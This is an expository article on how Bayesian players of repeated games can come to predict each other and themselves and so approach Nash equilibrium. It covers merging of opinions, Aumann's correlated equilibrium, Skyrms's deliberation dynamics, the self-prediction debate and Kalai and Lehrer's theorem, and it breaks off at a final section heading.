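# Self-Prediction, Mutual Prediction and Nash Equilibrium among Bayesian Agents

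## Games, Bayesian players and the problem of mutual prediction

In game theory, a Bayesian player assigns probabilities to the strategies the other players might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule as play goes on, and chooses whatever gives the highest expected payoff under them. This approach has a problem when the other players are Bayesian too, because each player's actions then depend on what that player expects the others to do. Beliefs that look sensible for one player can turn out false once another player acts on its own beliefs. A Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard description of a stable outcome, is a situation in which every player does as well as possible given what the others actually do. The definition doesn't specify how players who start out ignorant of one another would reach such an equilibrium.

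Economists took up that question in the 1980s. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that Bayesian players of a repeated game come close to an equilibrium if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies in play. Much of the later work is about whether players can hold such beliefs. The first broad positive answer relies on reflective oracles, introduced in 2015, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. In some recent models of idealised AI agents, the agent also predicts its own future actions.

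### Games, strategies and equilibria

A one-shot game consists of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a table of payoffs for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time and play once. In a repeated game, the same players play the same one-shot game round after round, here infinitely many times, and see one another's actions after each round. The history is the record of play so far.

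A strategy (called a policy in reinforcement learning) is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every history, including histories that never occur. Examples are "always heads", "toss a fair coin every round", and "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever", which game theorists call the grim trigger.

Players of an endless game need a way to add up infinitely many payoffs. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies the payoff in round t by γ^(t−1) for some γ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ returns it to the scale of a single round, so a player who gets 3 in every round has a discounted payoff of 3. A patient player has a γ close to 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) allows any sequence of weights with a finite sum, of which the weights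 γ^(t−1) are the most common example.

A player's best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by more than ε by changing strategy alone.

Two games serve as examples throughout. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin; player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

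| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable here, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. If player 1 shows heads with probability above one half, player 2 does best with tails, but then player 1 would also do better with tails. In the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, both players show each side with probability one half, and each wins half the time. If player 1 instead shows heads with probability 0.52 while player 2 keeps tossing a fair coin, player 2 could raise his chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.52 by always showing tails, so these strategies form a 0.02-Nash equilibrium.

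In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects.

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the repeated game, cooperation can also be an equilibrium. If both players follow the grim trigger, each gets 3 a round. A player who defects instead gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted payoff of 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ, which is no better than 3 as long as γ is at least one half. For patient players, the pair of grim triggers is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the pair in which both always defect. Because there are several equilibria, a proof that players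 reach one may not show which one they reach.

### Learning an opponent

Suppose player 1 is playing matching pennies and has two hypotheses about her opponent. She gives probability 0.01 to "always heads" and 0.99 to "a fair coin every round". Before the first round, her predicted probability of heads is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. This averaged prediction is called a mixture, and it behaves like a single strategy whose probability of heads changes with the history.

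Now she sees ten heads in a row. This run has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/1024 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of "always heads" is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1024), about 0.91, and her predicted chance of heads in round eleven is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5, about 0.96. The posterior passes one half at the seventh head, and a single tail at any point would make it zero permanently.

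If the opponent is deterministic, a player can give the opponent's true sequence of actions a small prior probability and still make few wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on Bayesian agents, gives a short argument that bounds the number of errors. Suppose she gives the true sequence prior probability c, and each round guesses whichever of two actions she thinks is likelier. When she guesses wrong, she has given the true action a probability of at most one half, so the probability she assigns to the whole true history falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below c, so she can guess wrong at most log₂(1/c) times. For c = 0.01, she makes at most six wrong guesses, however long the game lasts.

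If a Bayesian assigns prior probability zero to "always heads" and 1 to the fair coin, her posterior for "always heads" remains zero even after ten thousand heads, and she still predicts heads with probability one half. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it assigns positive probability to what the other players actually do.

### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this sort of learning works under very general conditions. Let P be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences of play, and let Q be the distribution a player believes in. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q, so the player rules out nothing that has a real chance of happening. After a history h, let d(h) be the largest gap |P(A | h) − Q(A | h)| over all events A. Blackwell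 and Dubins showed that if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then d(h) tends to zero as the history grows, with probability 1 under P.

The condition is strong because "all events" includes the next action, the next hundred actions, and statements about the infinite future, such as "player 2 will eventually play heads forever". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with the puzzle of the black ravens. After seeing only finitely many ravens, an observer whose beliefs meet the condition comes to believe, correctly, that all ravens are black.

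The proof in *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from QuantEcon's online course in quantitative economics, tracks the likelihood ratio Z = P(h)/Q(h), the true probability of the history so far divided by the probability the player gave it. Under the player's beliefs, the expected value of the next ratio equals the current one, and a non-negative quantity with this property converges. Absolute continuity makes the limit Z∞ strictly positive and finite on the histories that actually occur. The gap d(h) equals the expected distance between Z and Z∞, computed under Q after h, divided by 2Z. As Z converges, d(h) goes to zero because the expected distance shrinks to zero while Z approaches a positive limit. Intuitively, if new observations barely change the ratio, P and Q must give those observations nearly the same probabilities.

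The theorem has limits that matter for games. It doesn't give a rate at which forecasts merge, and merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin, a sceptic whose first forecast of heads was 0.11 and an optimist whose first was 0.89, and drew the coin's bias from the sceptic's prior so that the theorem applied. Over 80 simulated sequences, the average gap between their forecasts of the whole future was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The theorem also requires countably additive probabilities, for which the probability of an infinite union of separate events is the sum of their probabilities. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) covers looser kinds of opinion, some of which fail to merge.

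The most consequential limitation in games is that P is the distribution over what happens when all the players follow their actual strategies. Two players who cooperate forever in the prisoner's dilemma learn to predict cooperation perfectly, but neither observes how the other would have responded to a defection, so each can stay wrong about it.

### Dominance and absolute continuity

A grain of truth is a stronger condition than absolute continuity. If a player puts prior weight 0.01 on the true distribution, the probability Q(h) she gives any finite history h is at least 0.01 times its true probability P(h). Q then dominates P, which means that some fixed c > 0 satisfies Q(h) ≥ c·P(h) for every finite history h. (This is unrelated to a dominant strategy in game theory, which is one that is best whatever the other players do.) Dominance keeps the ratio P(h)/Q(h) at or below 1/c on every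 history, whereas absolute continuity only requires the ratio to stay bounded along almost every true sequence of play, with a bound that can differ between sequences.

Absolute continuity can hold even when dominance fails. Suppose player 2 plays heads until he switches to tails, which he does with probability one half in each round, starting with the first. After switching, he plays tails forever. Player 1 has the pattern right but thinks the chance of a switch in each round is three quarters. The true probability that the first tail comes in round n is 2^(−n), and she gives it 3 × 4^(−n), so her probability is 3 × 2^(−n) times the true one. This ratio has no positive lower bound, so dominance fails. Absolute continuity still holds because player 2 is certain to switch eventually and she gives positive probability to every switching time. After the switch, both distributions give probability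 one to tails in every later round.

A weaker condition than absolute continuity is that Q gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur. This is not enough to make the gap d(h) shrink to zero. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin every round, and player 1 believes that he uses a coin of some fixed bias, with a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1. After k heads in n rounds she predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which converges to one half. The long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half with true probability 1, but player 1 gives this event probability zero because a uniform prior gives zero to any single bias, and no finite amount of data changes that. As QuantEcon points out for priors of this kind, d(h) therefore stays at 1 forever, even though the forecast of the next toss converges to the true probability.

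Convergence for the next few rounds alone is called weak merging, and convergence for the whole future strong merging. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports Kalai and Lehrer's 1994 converse to the merging theorem: if a player gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur, and her predictions merge strongly with the truth, then absolute continuity must hold. Predicting accurately one round at a time requires a much weaker condition. The uniform prior gives each history of length n at least 1/(n + 1) of its true probability, so it dominates with a coefficient that shrinks slowly. *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* shows that any coefficient that shrinks more slowly than exponentially suffices for predictions that are accurate on average over time, though such a predictor may still be badly wrong in infinitely many rounds.

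### The circularity of expanding priors

So far, the opponents' behavior, like a coin's, has not depended on what player 1 believes. A Bayesian opponent chooses his strategy based on what he expects her to do, which makes a grain of truth hard to guarantee.

Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1 assigns probability 0.6 to player 2 playing "always heads" and 0.4 to "always tails". Her best response is to show heads in round one and then keep repeating whatever he showed in that round. If player 2 adds this strategy to his prior and gives it nearly all the weight, his best response is to show tails first, which beats her heads, and then heads forever, which beats her tails. Her prior doesn't include that strategy, so when he switches to heads in round two, she sees a sequence of moves to which she had given probability zero.

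She can add the missing strategy, "tails once, then heads", to her list. Suppose she gives it a weight of 0.1, with 0.6 on "always heads" and 0.3 on "always tails". After an opening tail, she still gives another tail a probability of 0.75, so she shows tails in round two. From round three on, she repeats his second move. His best response is now tails, then heads, then tails forever, which is again missing from her list. Each strategy she adds in this way delays the decisive switch by one round.

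Adding the whole series at once does not help. Suppose her list contains every strategy that alternates for some finite number of rounds and then repeats the same move forever, and suppose that after each switch she thinks it was more likely than not his last. Her best response is then to copy his latest move. His best response to a copier is to alternate forever, a strategy that is not on her list.

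*New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of a result on this problem, describes the general pattern. If each agent considers a large list of strategies, the opponent's best strategy is usually outside the list, and adding it creates a new best strategy that is also outside. A fixed point would stop this process. It is a class of strategies such that, when every player's prior covers the class, every player's Bayes-optimal strategy (the one that maximises expected discounted payoff under her beliefs) is also in the class.

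Wyeth and colleagues note that any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial fixed point, in which each player starts out certain of the other's actual strategy and so learns nothing. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive probability to every strategy in it.

A small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to Kalai and Lehrer, lies between these. Unless the other player defects, each strategy cooperates either forever or up to some round t, after which it always defects. If the other player defects, it defects from then on. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class therefore keeps defecting, and the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Whatever her prior over the class, her best response is to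 cooperate until some round t and then defect, which is also a strategy in the class.

Adding a single strategy can break this arrangement. MIRI's example is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 very probably always defects but may be playing tit for tat. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, her best opening move is to defect if the probability of tit for tat is below about 0.59. If he cooperated in that round, she should cooperate from then on; otherwise she should keep defecting. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. If player 2's prior covers only that class, he takes her opening defection as proof that she always defects. When she cooperates in round two, he cannot update by Bayes' rule, because he would have to divide zero by zero.

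The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that is closed in this way. How large the class must be is partly a matter of taste, but most people would be satisfied with one that contains every strategy a computer program could follow.

### Predicting others, predicting oneself, and reflective consistency

A player can do without a prior by computing what the other will do, but this fails when both players try it. Suppose both strategies are programs and each player knows the other's code. Player 1 can run player 2's program and respond to the output, provided that program does not simulate player 1 in turn. If it does, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and, as Wyeth and colleagues observe, neither simulation ever finishes. Giving both players more computing power does not solve the problem. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 had an infallible forecast of player 2's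 move. If player 2 could compute that forecast, he would show the other side of his coin, and the forecast would be false.

In such cases, a player has to predict the others correctly and also predict herself. Self-prediction doesn't come up in most of game theory, because a player picks her own strategy and so knows it. Kalai and Lehrer's model builds in that assumption. But player 2's behaviour depends on what he expects of player 1, so to predict him she needs some idea of how she appears to him. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives the agent probabilities over its own future actions, because an agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. This distribution is a self-model.

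The remaining demand is reflective consistency, which here means that the players' beliefs about themselves and each other agree with what they do when they act on those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "consistent mutual prediction" for nearly the same thing. A player can meet either of the other demands without meeting this one. Suppose a player is sure she will cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but then works out her payoffs and defects. Her self-model was definite but wrong, even though she may have predicted the other player correctly.

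Matching pennies shows how restrictive the condition can be. Player 1 wins if the pennies match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Let q be the probability that both players give to player 1 showing heads in a single round. If q is above 1/2, player 2 shows tails. Player 1 foresees this and also shows tails, so q should have been 0. If q is below 1/2, player 2 shows heads and player 1 matches him, so q should have been 1. Only q = 1/2 can be correct. At that value player 2 is indifferent between heads and tails, so he could show tails every time and still maximise his expected payoff. But then player 1 would no longer be indifferent, and q would be wrong again. The belief is correct only if both players show each side half the time, even though they have no reason to prefer either.

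## Equilibrium as consistent belief, up to 1995

The definition of a Nash equilibrium gives players no reason to play one. Each player should play their part if they expect the other to do the same. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, conceded that many people would find this argument consistent but circular. Bayesians also objected that a player who can assign probabilities to anything, including the other players' choices, can pick whatever is best under those probabilities and doesn't seem to need the idea of an equilibrium. Aumann answered that Bayesian reasoning leads to an equilibrium by itself, though to a broader kind than Nash's.

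### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by doing something else, as long as the others follow the mediator's suggestions. For two players, let p(j, k) be the probability that the mediator suggests j to player 1 and k to player 2, and let u(j, k) be player 1's payoff. The condition for player 1 is that, for every action j and every alternative j′,

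Σₖ p(j, k) · [u(j, k) − u(j′, k)] ≥ 0,

and player 2 must satisfy the matching condition. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which each player either yields or holds firm.

| | Player 2: yield | Player 2: hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: hold firm** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator gives probability one third to each cell except the one where both hold firm. If he tells player 1 to hold firm, she knows that player 2 is yielding, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. If he tells her to yield, player 2 is equally likely to yield or hold firm, so she gets 4 on average by yielding and would get 3.5 by holding firm. She therefore follows the suggestion in both cases, as does player 2, and each expects 5.

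The game has three Nash equilibria, and none gives both players at least 5. In two of them, one player yields and gets 2 while the other holds firm and gets 7. In the third, each player independently yields with probability two thirds and has an expected payoff of 4⅔. A lottery over the three equilibria cannot give both players an expected payoff of 5 either, because their expected payoffs add up to at most 9⅓ in each equilibrium.

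Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's action independently. In some games the wider concept adds nothing. A mediator cannot get anyone to cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, Aumann notes, correlated equilibria are only mixtures of the players' optimal strategies. Matching pennies therefore has only one correlated equilibrium, which gives each of the four outcomes probability one quarter.

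### One's own action as part of the state

In Aumann's theorem, players reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator if they are rational and share a prior. He starts with a finite set of states of the world. Each state specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including both their own action and the other players' actions. Each player has some information about which state is the true one, and always knows their own action. All players have the same prior over the states, so their probabilities differ only because their information does. A player is Bayes rational at a state if the action they take there has the highest expected payoff given their information.

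If every player is Bayes rational at every state, the prior distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium. Rationality at every state amounts to common knowledge of rationality, which means all players are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on.

To prove this, suppose player 1 considers doing j′ whenever she would have done j. At each state where she does j, j is at least as good as j′ given her information. This remains true when we average over those states, weighted by their prior probabilities, so she cannot expect to gain from the switch. This is the inequality above, with the state of the world playing the mediator's role. The converse also holds, since any correlated equilibrium can serve as the set of states for some group of rational players.

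A state fixes what player 1 does before she has chosen, which may seem odd. Aumann replied that the model takes the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose. Player 1 has to take up that point of view too, because she has to work out what player 2 expects, and he doesn't know her choice. She draws her conclusions about his choice from the information that led to her own, rather than treating her own choice as a clue.

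This also gives a new interpretation of the equilibrium in matching pennies. In Aumann's account, each player knows which side they will show and does not randomize, and the probability of one half describes the other player's uncertainty about that choice.

### The common prior

Aumann described the common prior as the only part of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. Without it, the theorem gives only a "subjective" correlated equilibrium, in which each player's inequality uses that player's own prior. In matching pennies, suppose player 1's prior gives probability one half to both players showing heads and one half to both showing tails, while player 2's is split equally between the two mismatches. Player 1 is then certain that player 2 will show the same side as she does, and player 2 is certain that player 1 will show the opposite side to his. Both are rational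 at every state and certain of winning, although only one can win. Aumann showed that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions, a subjective correlated equilibrium can give each player an expected payoff as close as you like to their highest payoff in the table.

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that common knowledge of rationality, with no further assumptions, implies correlated rationalizability. An action is correlated rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players that includes only actions that are themselves correlated rationalizable. In matching pennies, both heads and tails meet this condition, so common knowledge of rationality rules out neither action.

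Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people with different information may reasonably disagree, but people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for doing so. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial, and Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that Bayesian rationality makes correlated equilibrium unavoidable. The assumption also fits strangers poorly. If two players start with different lists of hypotheses about each other, as in the examples of expanding priors, they don't have a common prior, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them.

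### When conjectures form a Nash equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium describes play across all states. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what players must know in one particular state for Nash equilibrium to apply. If each player is rational and knows what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium because each is playing a best response. Usually, though, each player has only a conjecture, a probability distribution over the other players' actions. Aumann and Brandenburger gave conditions under which these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

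Two players' conjectures, their beliefs about what the other will do, form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other's conjecture is. ("Knows" here means "assigns probability one to".) Suppose that in matching pennies player 2 gives positive probability to player 1 showing heads. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture and that she is rational, so heads must be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds for every action that either player thinks the other might take. If we read each conjecture as a mixed strategy of the player it is about, the two are therefore best responses to each other. The players need no common prior, and neither needs to know that the other knows any of this. Because the equilibrium is in their conjectures, their actual moves may be any that the conjectures allow, such as both showing heads.

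The theorem fails if any of the three conditions is missing. Suppose two rational players of the prisoner's dilemma both defect, each certain that the other will cooperate and each knowing that the other expects this. Their conjectures form the pair "cooperate, cooperate", which is not an equilibrium. Both players are rational, but each believes the other is irrational. If each instead believes the other is rational but has payoffs that favour cooperation, the conjectures are the same, but the players lack knowledge of each other's payoffs. The third condition, knowledge of each other's conjectures, can fail in matching pennies. Suppose each player is certain that the other will show heads. These conjectures are not an equilibrium either, because player 2 would do better with tails. Player 1 can hold her belief while knowing his payoffs and his rationality only because she wrongly thinks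 he expects tails from her.

With three or more players, players 1 and 2 may disagree about what player 3 will do, and player 3 may think that the choices of players 1 and 2 are correlated. Neither problem can arise with two players. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore also require a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. Payoffs and rationality still only have to be known to every player.

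They show why with a variant of matching pennies in which player 3 bets on the result by choosing "west" or "east". West pays 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they don't, while east always pays 2. In the only Nash equilibrium the pennies match half the time, so west pays 1.5 on average and player 3 chooses east. But if player 3 thinks that each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails, and that the two will match with probability three quarters, west has an expected payoff of 2.25 and player 3 chooses it. Players 1 and 2 regard each other's pennies as fair and expect west. The players agree about what each individual player will do, and all three can be rational with their beliefs common knowledge, yet their conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium. In this version they have no common prior.

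Even with a common prior, the conjectures may not form an equilibrium if everyone knows them but they are not common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger construct three situations that players 1 and 2 can tell apart, while player 3 sometimes cannot distinguish two neighbouring ones. Player 3 then considers a match in one situation three times as likely as a mismatch in the next. In the middle situation, everyone knows everyone's conjecture, player 3 again bets on west, and the conjectures again fail to form an equilibrium. With more situations, they can still fail to do so even if everyone knows that everyone knows the conjectures, and so on to any finite depth.

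The conjectures must also cover the other players' choices jointly. In another example, it is common knowledge that each player regards each of the others, considered individually, as equally likely to choose either action. Player 1 chooses "up", which yields a payoff only if players 2 and 3 choose certain combinations of actions, and she is sure that they will. If they chose independently, "up" would yield a payoff only half the time, and she would switch to "down".

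Together, the two requirements rule out this kind of correlation. If player 1's conjecture is common knowledge, it is the same whichever action she takes. Under the common prior, her action is then independent of everyone else's. The same holds for every player, so all the actions are independent, and each player's opponents share one conjecture about her.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can play an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. The most demanding condition is knowledge of what others think. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know what the salesman thinks if she knows the statistics he uses on how customers bargain, but they caution against making too much of this example.

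### Deliberation as a process

In these theorems the players already have their beliefs when they act. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms described how players might arrive at those beliefs by thinking. A player's state of indecision is a set of probabilities over her own possible acts. She works out the expected payoff of each act and shifts some probability towards the better ones. The other player has been doing the same, which changes the first player's expected payoffs, so she repeats the process.

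One of the rules Skyrms used comes from a construction in John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides from 2012, presents it in terms of "covetability". The covetability of an act A, written cov(A), is the amount by which its expected payoff exceeds that of the current state of indecision, or zero if it doesn't. The new probability of A is

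p′(A) = (p(A) + cov(A)) / (1 + sum of the covetabilities of all acts).

Suppose that in matching pennies player 1, who wants to match, starts with a 0.8 probability of showing heads, and player 2, who wants to mismatch, starts with a 0.3 probability. For player 1, heads is worth 0.3 and tails 0.7, and her current state is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Tails is worth 0.32 more than her current state, so its covetability is 0.32. Heads is worth less, so its covetability is zero. Her new probability of heads is 0.8/1.32, or about 0.61. For player 2, tails is worth 0.8 and his current state is worth 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The covetability of tails is 0.18, so his probability of heads falls to 0.3/1.18, or about 0.25.

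After one more step, player 1's probability of heads is about 0.47. Since this is below one half, player 2 now prefers heads and starts to move back. After five steps the two probabilities are about 0.30 and 0.50.

Deliberation comes to rest when no act of either player is better than that player's current state. Each player's state of indecision is then a best response to the other's, so the resting points are exactly the Nash equilibria. Pacuit explains that this holds for every rule that "seeks the good". Such a rule raises the probability of an act only if the act is better than the current state, and it raises the total probability of the better acts whenever any exist. Skyrms also studied a rule that does not meet this standard, the "Darwin" rule from evolutionary game theory. It multiplies the probability of each act by the ratio of the act's expected payoff to that of the current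 state. An act with probability zero therefore stays at zero, so two players who start certain that they will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma never leave that state, although it is not an equilibrium.

The players may also never settle. In matching pennies, the rule above keeps them circling the equilibrium, and they move away from it even if they start close. If player 1 starts at 0.51 and player 2 at 0.50, the next values are 0.51 and about 0.495, which is slightly further from the equilibrium. Smaller steps make the circle narrower.

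All this requires a good deal of common knowledge. To revise her probability a second time, player 1 needs player 2's new probability of heads, which she can get only by doing his calculation herself, using her own earlier probability. He does the same for her. Both must therefore know the payoffs, the starting probabilities and the revision rule, and know that the other knows them. They avoid the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other because each step uses only numbers from the step before. The result also depends on who deliberates with whom. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* finds that if players interact only locally, deliberation may lead to states that match none of the game's Nash equilibria.

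### Probabilities for one's own acts

Skyrms's players assign probabilities to their own acts while still choosing between them. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had objected to this idea. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the objection. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not assign probability zero or one to any of her options. The strong thesis, the one that threatens Skyrms's account, is that she assigns them no probabilities at all.

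Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, starts from the common view that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which she would bet on it. Suppose an agent thinks option A worse than option B by 4 units. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, which makes A the better option, so she takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but gains her only 2, so she turns it down. Because her willingness to bet depends on the gain rather than the odds, she has no betting rate for A and therefore, on this view, no probability for it.

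Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, denies that agents should assign probabilities to their own options, because doing so would leave them nothing to choose between. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and can buy a bet that pays 1 if she does A. Since she can buy the bet and then do A, she should be willing to pay any price up to 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do A. But Levi holds that something an agent is certain she won't do is not an option for her. A would then be her only option, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He claims only that such probabilities are useless for deliberation, not that assigning them is incoherent.

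Rabinowicz replied to both. He argued that Spohn's agent must be certain that she will do A once she has bet on it. This requires her to be certain of her own rationality, and such an agent, if she can work out what is rational, would know her choice in advance, which contradicts even the weak thesis. Against Levi, he pointed out that someone may be willing to bet on A and do A together but not to make the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but if he has any doubt that he will change lanes, he had better not accelerate. Levi answered that the agent cannot have this doubt while deliberating, since she controls both the bet and the act.

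In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), the philosopher James Joyce argues that Levi's case rests on a flawed model of how belief is measured. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) points out a gap in Levi's reasoning, since an agent can be certain that she will choose rationally while still deliberating to find out which option is rational. Hájek also shows that, under the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities for her choice of wine tonight must disappear when she starts to deliberate and return when she finishes, though she has learned nothing that would explain either change. If she believes that her twin will choose whatever she chooses, she can't have a probability for the twin's choice either. The twin case matters for mutual prediction because a ban on predicting one's own choices would also rule out predicting anyone whose choices one thinks are linked to them.

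The objection affects the three accounts of equilibrium to different degrees. Aumann and Brandenburger's conjectures are about the other players, and each player knows her own action because she has chosen it. Aumann's common prior does cover a player's own actions, and Rabinowicz says the strong thesis might have serious consequences for it. But Levi allows agents to predict choices they are not currently making, so a player could hold Aumann's prior before she starts to deliberate. Skyrms cannot give this reply, because his players use probabilities for their own actions during deliberation. However, Levi's charge of uselessness seems weakest against Skyrms, because player 1 needs her own probability of heads to work out what player 2 will do next.

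Part of the disagreement may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) accepts the thesis if probabilities are defined by betting behaviour, but shows that the thesis fails if that definition is extended slightly. Others think a real problem remains. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, and *Prediction and Decision* (2026) maintains that predicting an act and deciding on it are distinct, even though both give the agent a view of her own future.

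### Where the beliefs come from

None of these accounts explains how players come to hold mutually consistent beliefs. Aumann treats the prior and the players' information as given. Aumann and Brandenburger say that their framework describes what players do and believe, not why. Skyrms explains how beliefs change, but his players must already know each other's starting probabilities, which can decide the outcome. In chicken, deliberation leads to the equilibrium where player 1 yields and player 2 holds firm if both players start out fairly sure of those choices, and to the other one if they start with the roles reversed.

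Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that Bayesian theory places no constraints on what players expect of each other, and that game theorists should ask psychologists instead. Aumann objected that they had ignored the need for a rational player to consider how the others reason about him. This requirement limits the beliefs that players can hold together, but it doesn't determine which of those beliefs two strangers start with. Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated play, in which players with different initial beliefs can learn from what the others do.

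## Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem, 1993

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players learn from repeated play and no player's beliefs rule out what actually happens, their behaviour comes to resemble an equilibrium. The players do not need a common prior, and unlike those in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, they do not need to know one another's payoffs, rationality or conjectures.

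### The setting

The players repeat the same finite game for infinitely many rounds and see every action after each round. Each player knows her own payoffs and has her own discount factor γ. She may know nothing about the others' payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this information wouldn't help her, because she doesn't assume the others play optimally.

Each player has a probability distribution over each opponent's strategies, and she treats the opponents' strategies as independent of one another. Together with her own strategy, which she knows, these beliefs give a distribution Q over infinite sequences of play. The strategies that the players actually use give the true distribution P.

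Kalai and Lehrer also assume that each player's strategy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it is a best response to her own beliefs, and that P is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's Q. A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the second assumption. Because this assumption concerns play rather than strategies, player 1 may give probability zero to player 2's actual strategy if she gives positive probability to another that leads to the same moves.

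### What the players learn

The theorem needs a precise sense in which two distributions over the whole future are nearly the same. P is ε-close to Q if there is a set S of infinite sequences of play such that P(S) and Q(S) are both greater than 1 − ε, and every event A inside S satisfies

(1 − ε)·Q(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ (1 + ε)·Q(A).

Outside S the two distributions may disagree completely, but play rarely goes there. The probabilities they assign to any event therefore differ by at most 2ε. This standard is demanding because it covers the infinite future. Coins with a 0.5 and a 0.501 chance of heads lead to almost the same forecast of the next toss, but their long-run frequencies of heads differ with probability 1. The two distributions over infinite sequences are therefore not ε-close for any ε below 1.

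One set of strategies plays ε-like another if the two produce ε-close distributions of play. A pair of players who follow the grim trigger and a pair who cooperate unconditionally play ε-like each other for every ε, since both pairs cooperate forever, but only the grim-trigger pair can be an equilibrium.

Kalai and Lehrer's first result is about prediction and doesn't require the players to be rational. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to a player's Q, then for every ε > 0 and almost every sequence of play, there is a round T such that, at every round from T on, the players' actual strategies for the rest of the game play ε-like the strategies she expects.

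The second result also assumes Bayes-optimal play and requires absolute continuity for every player. For every ε > 0 and almost every sequence of play, there is a round T such that, from T on, the players' strategies for the rest of the game play ε-like some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. T depends on ε and on the sequence of play, and the players get no signal that they have reached it. The equilibrium that their play resembles may change from one round to the next.

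### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

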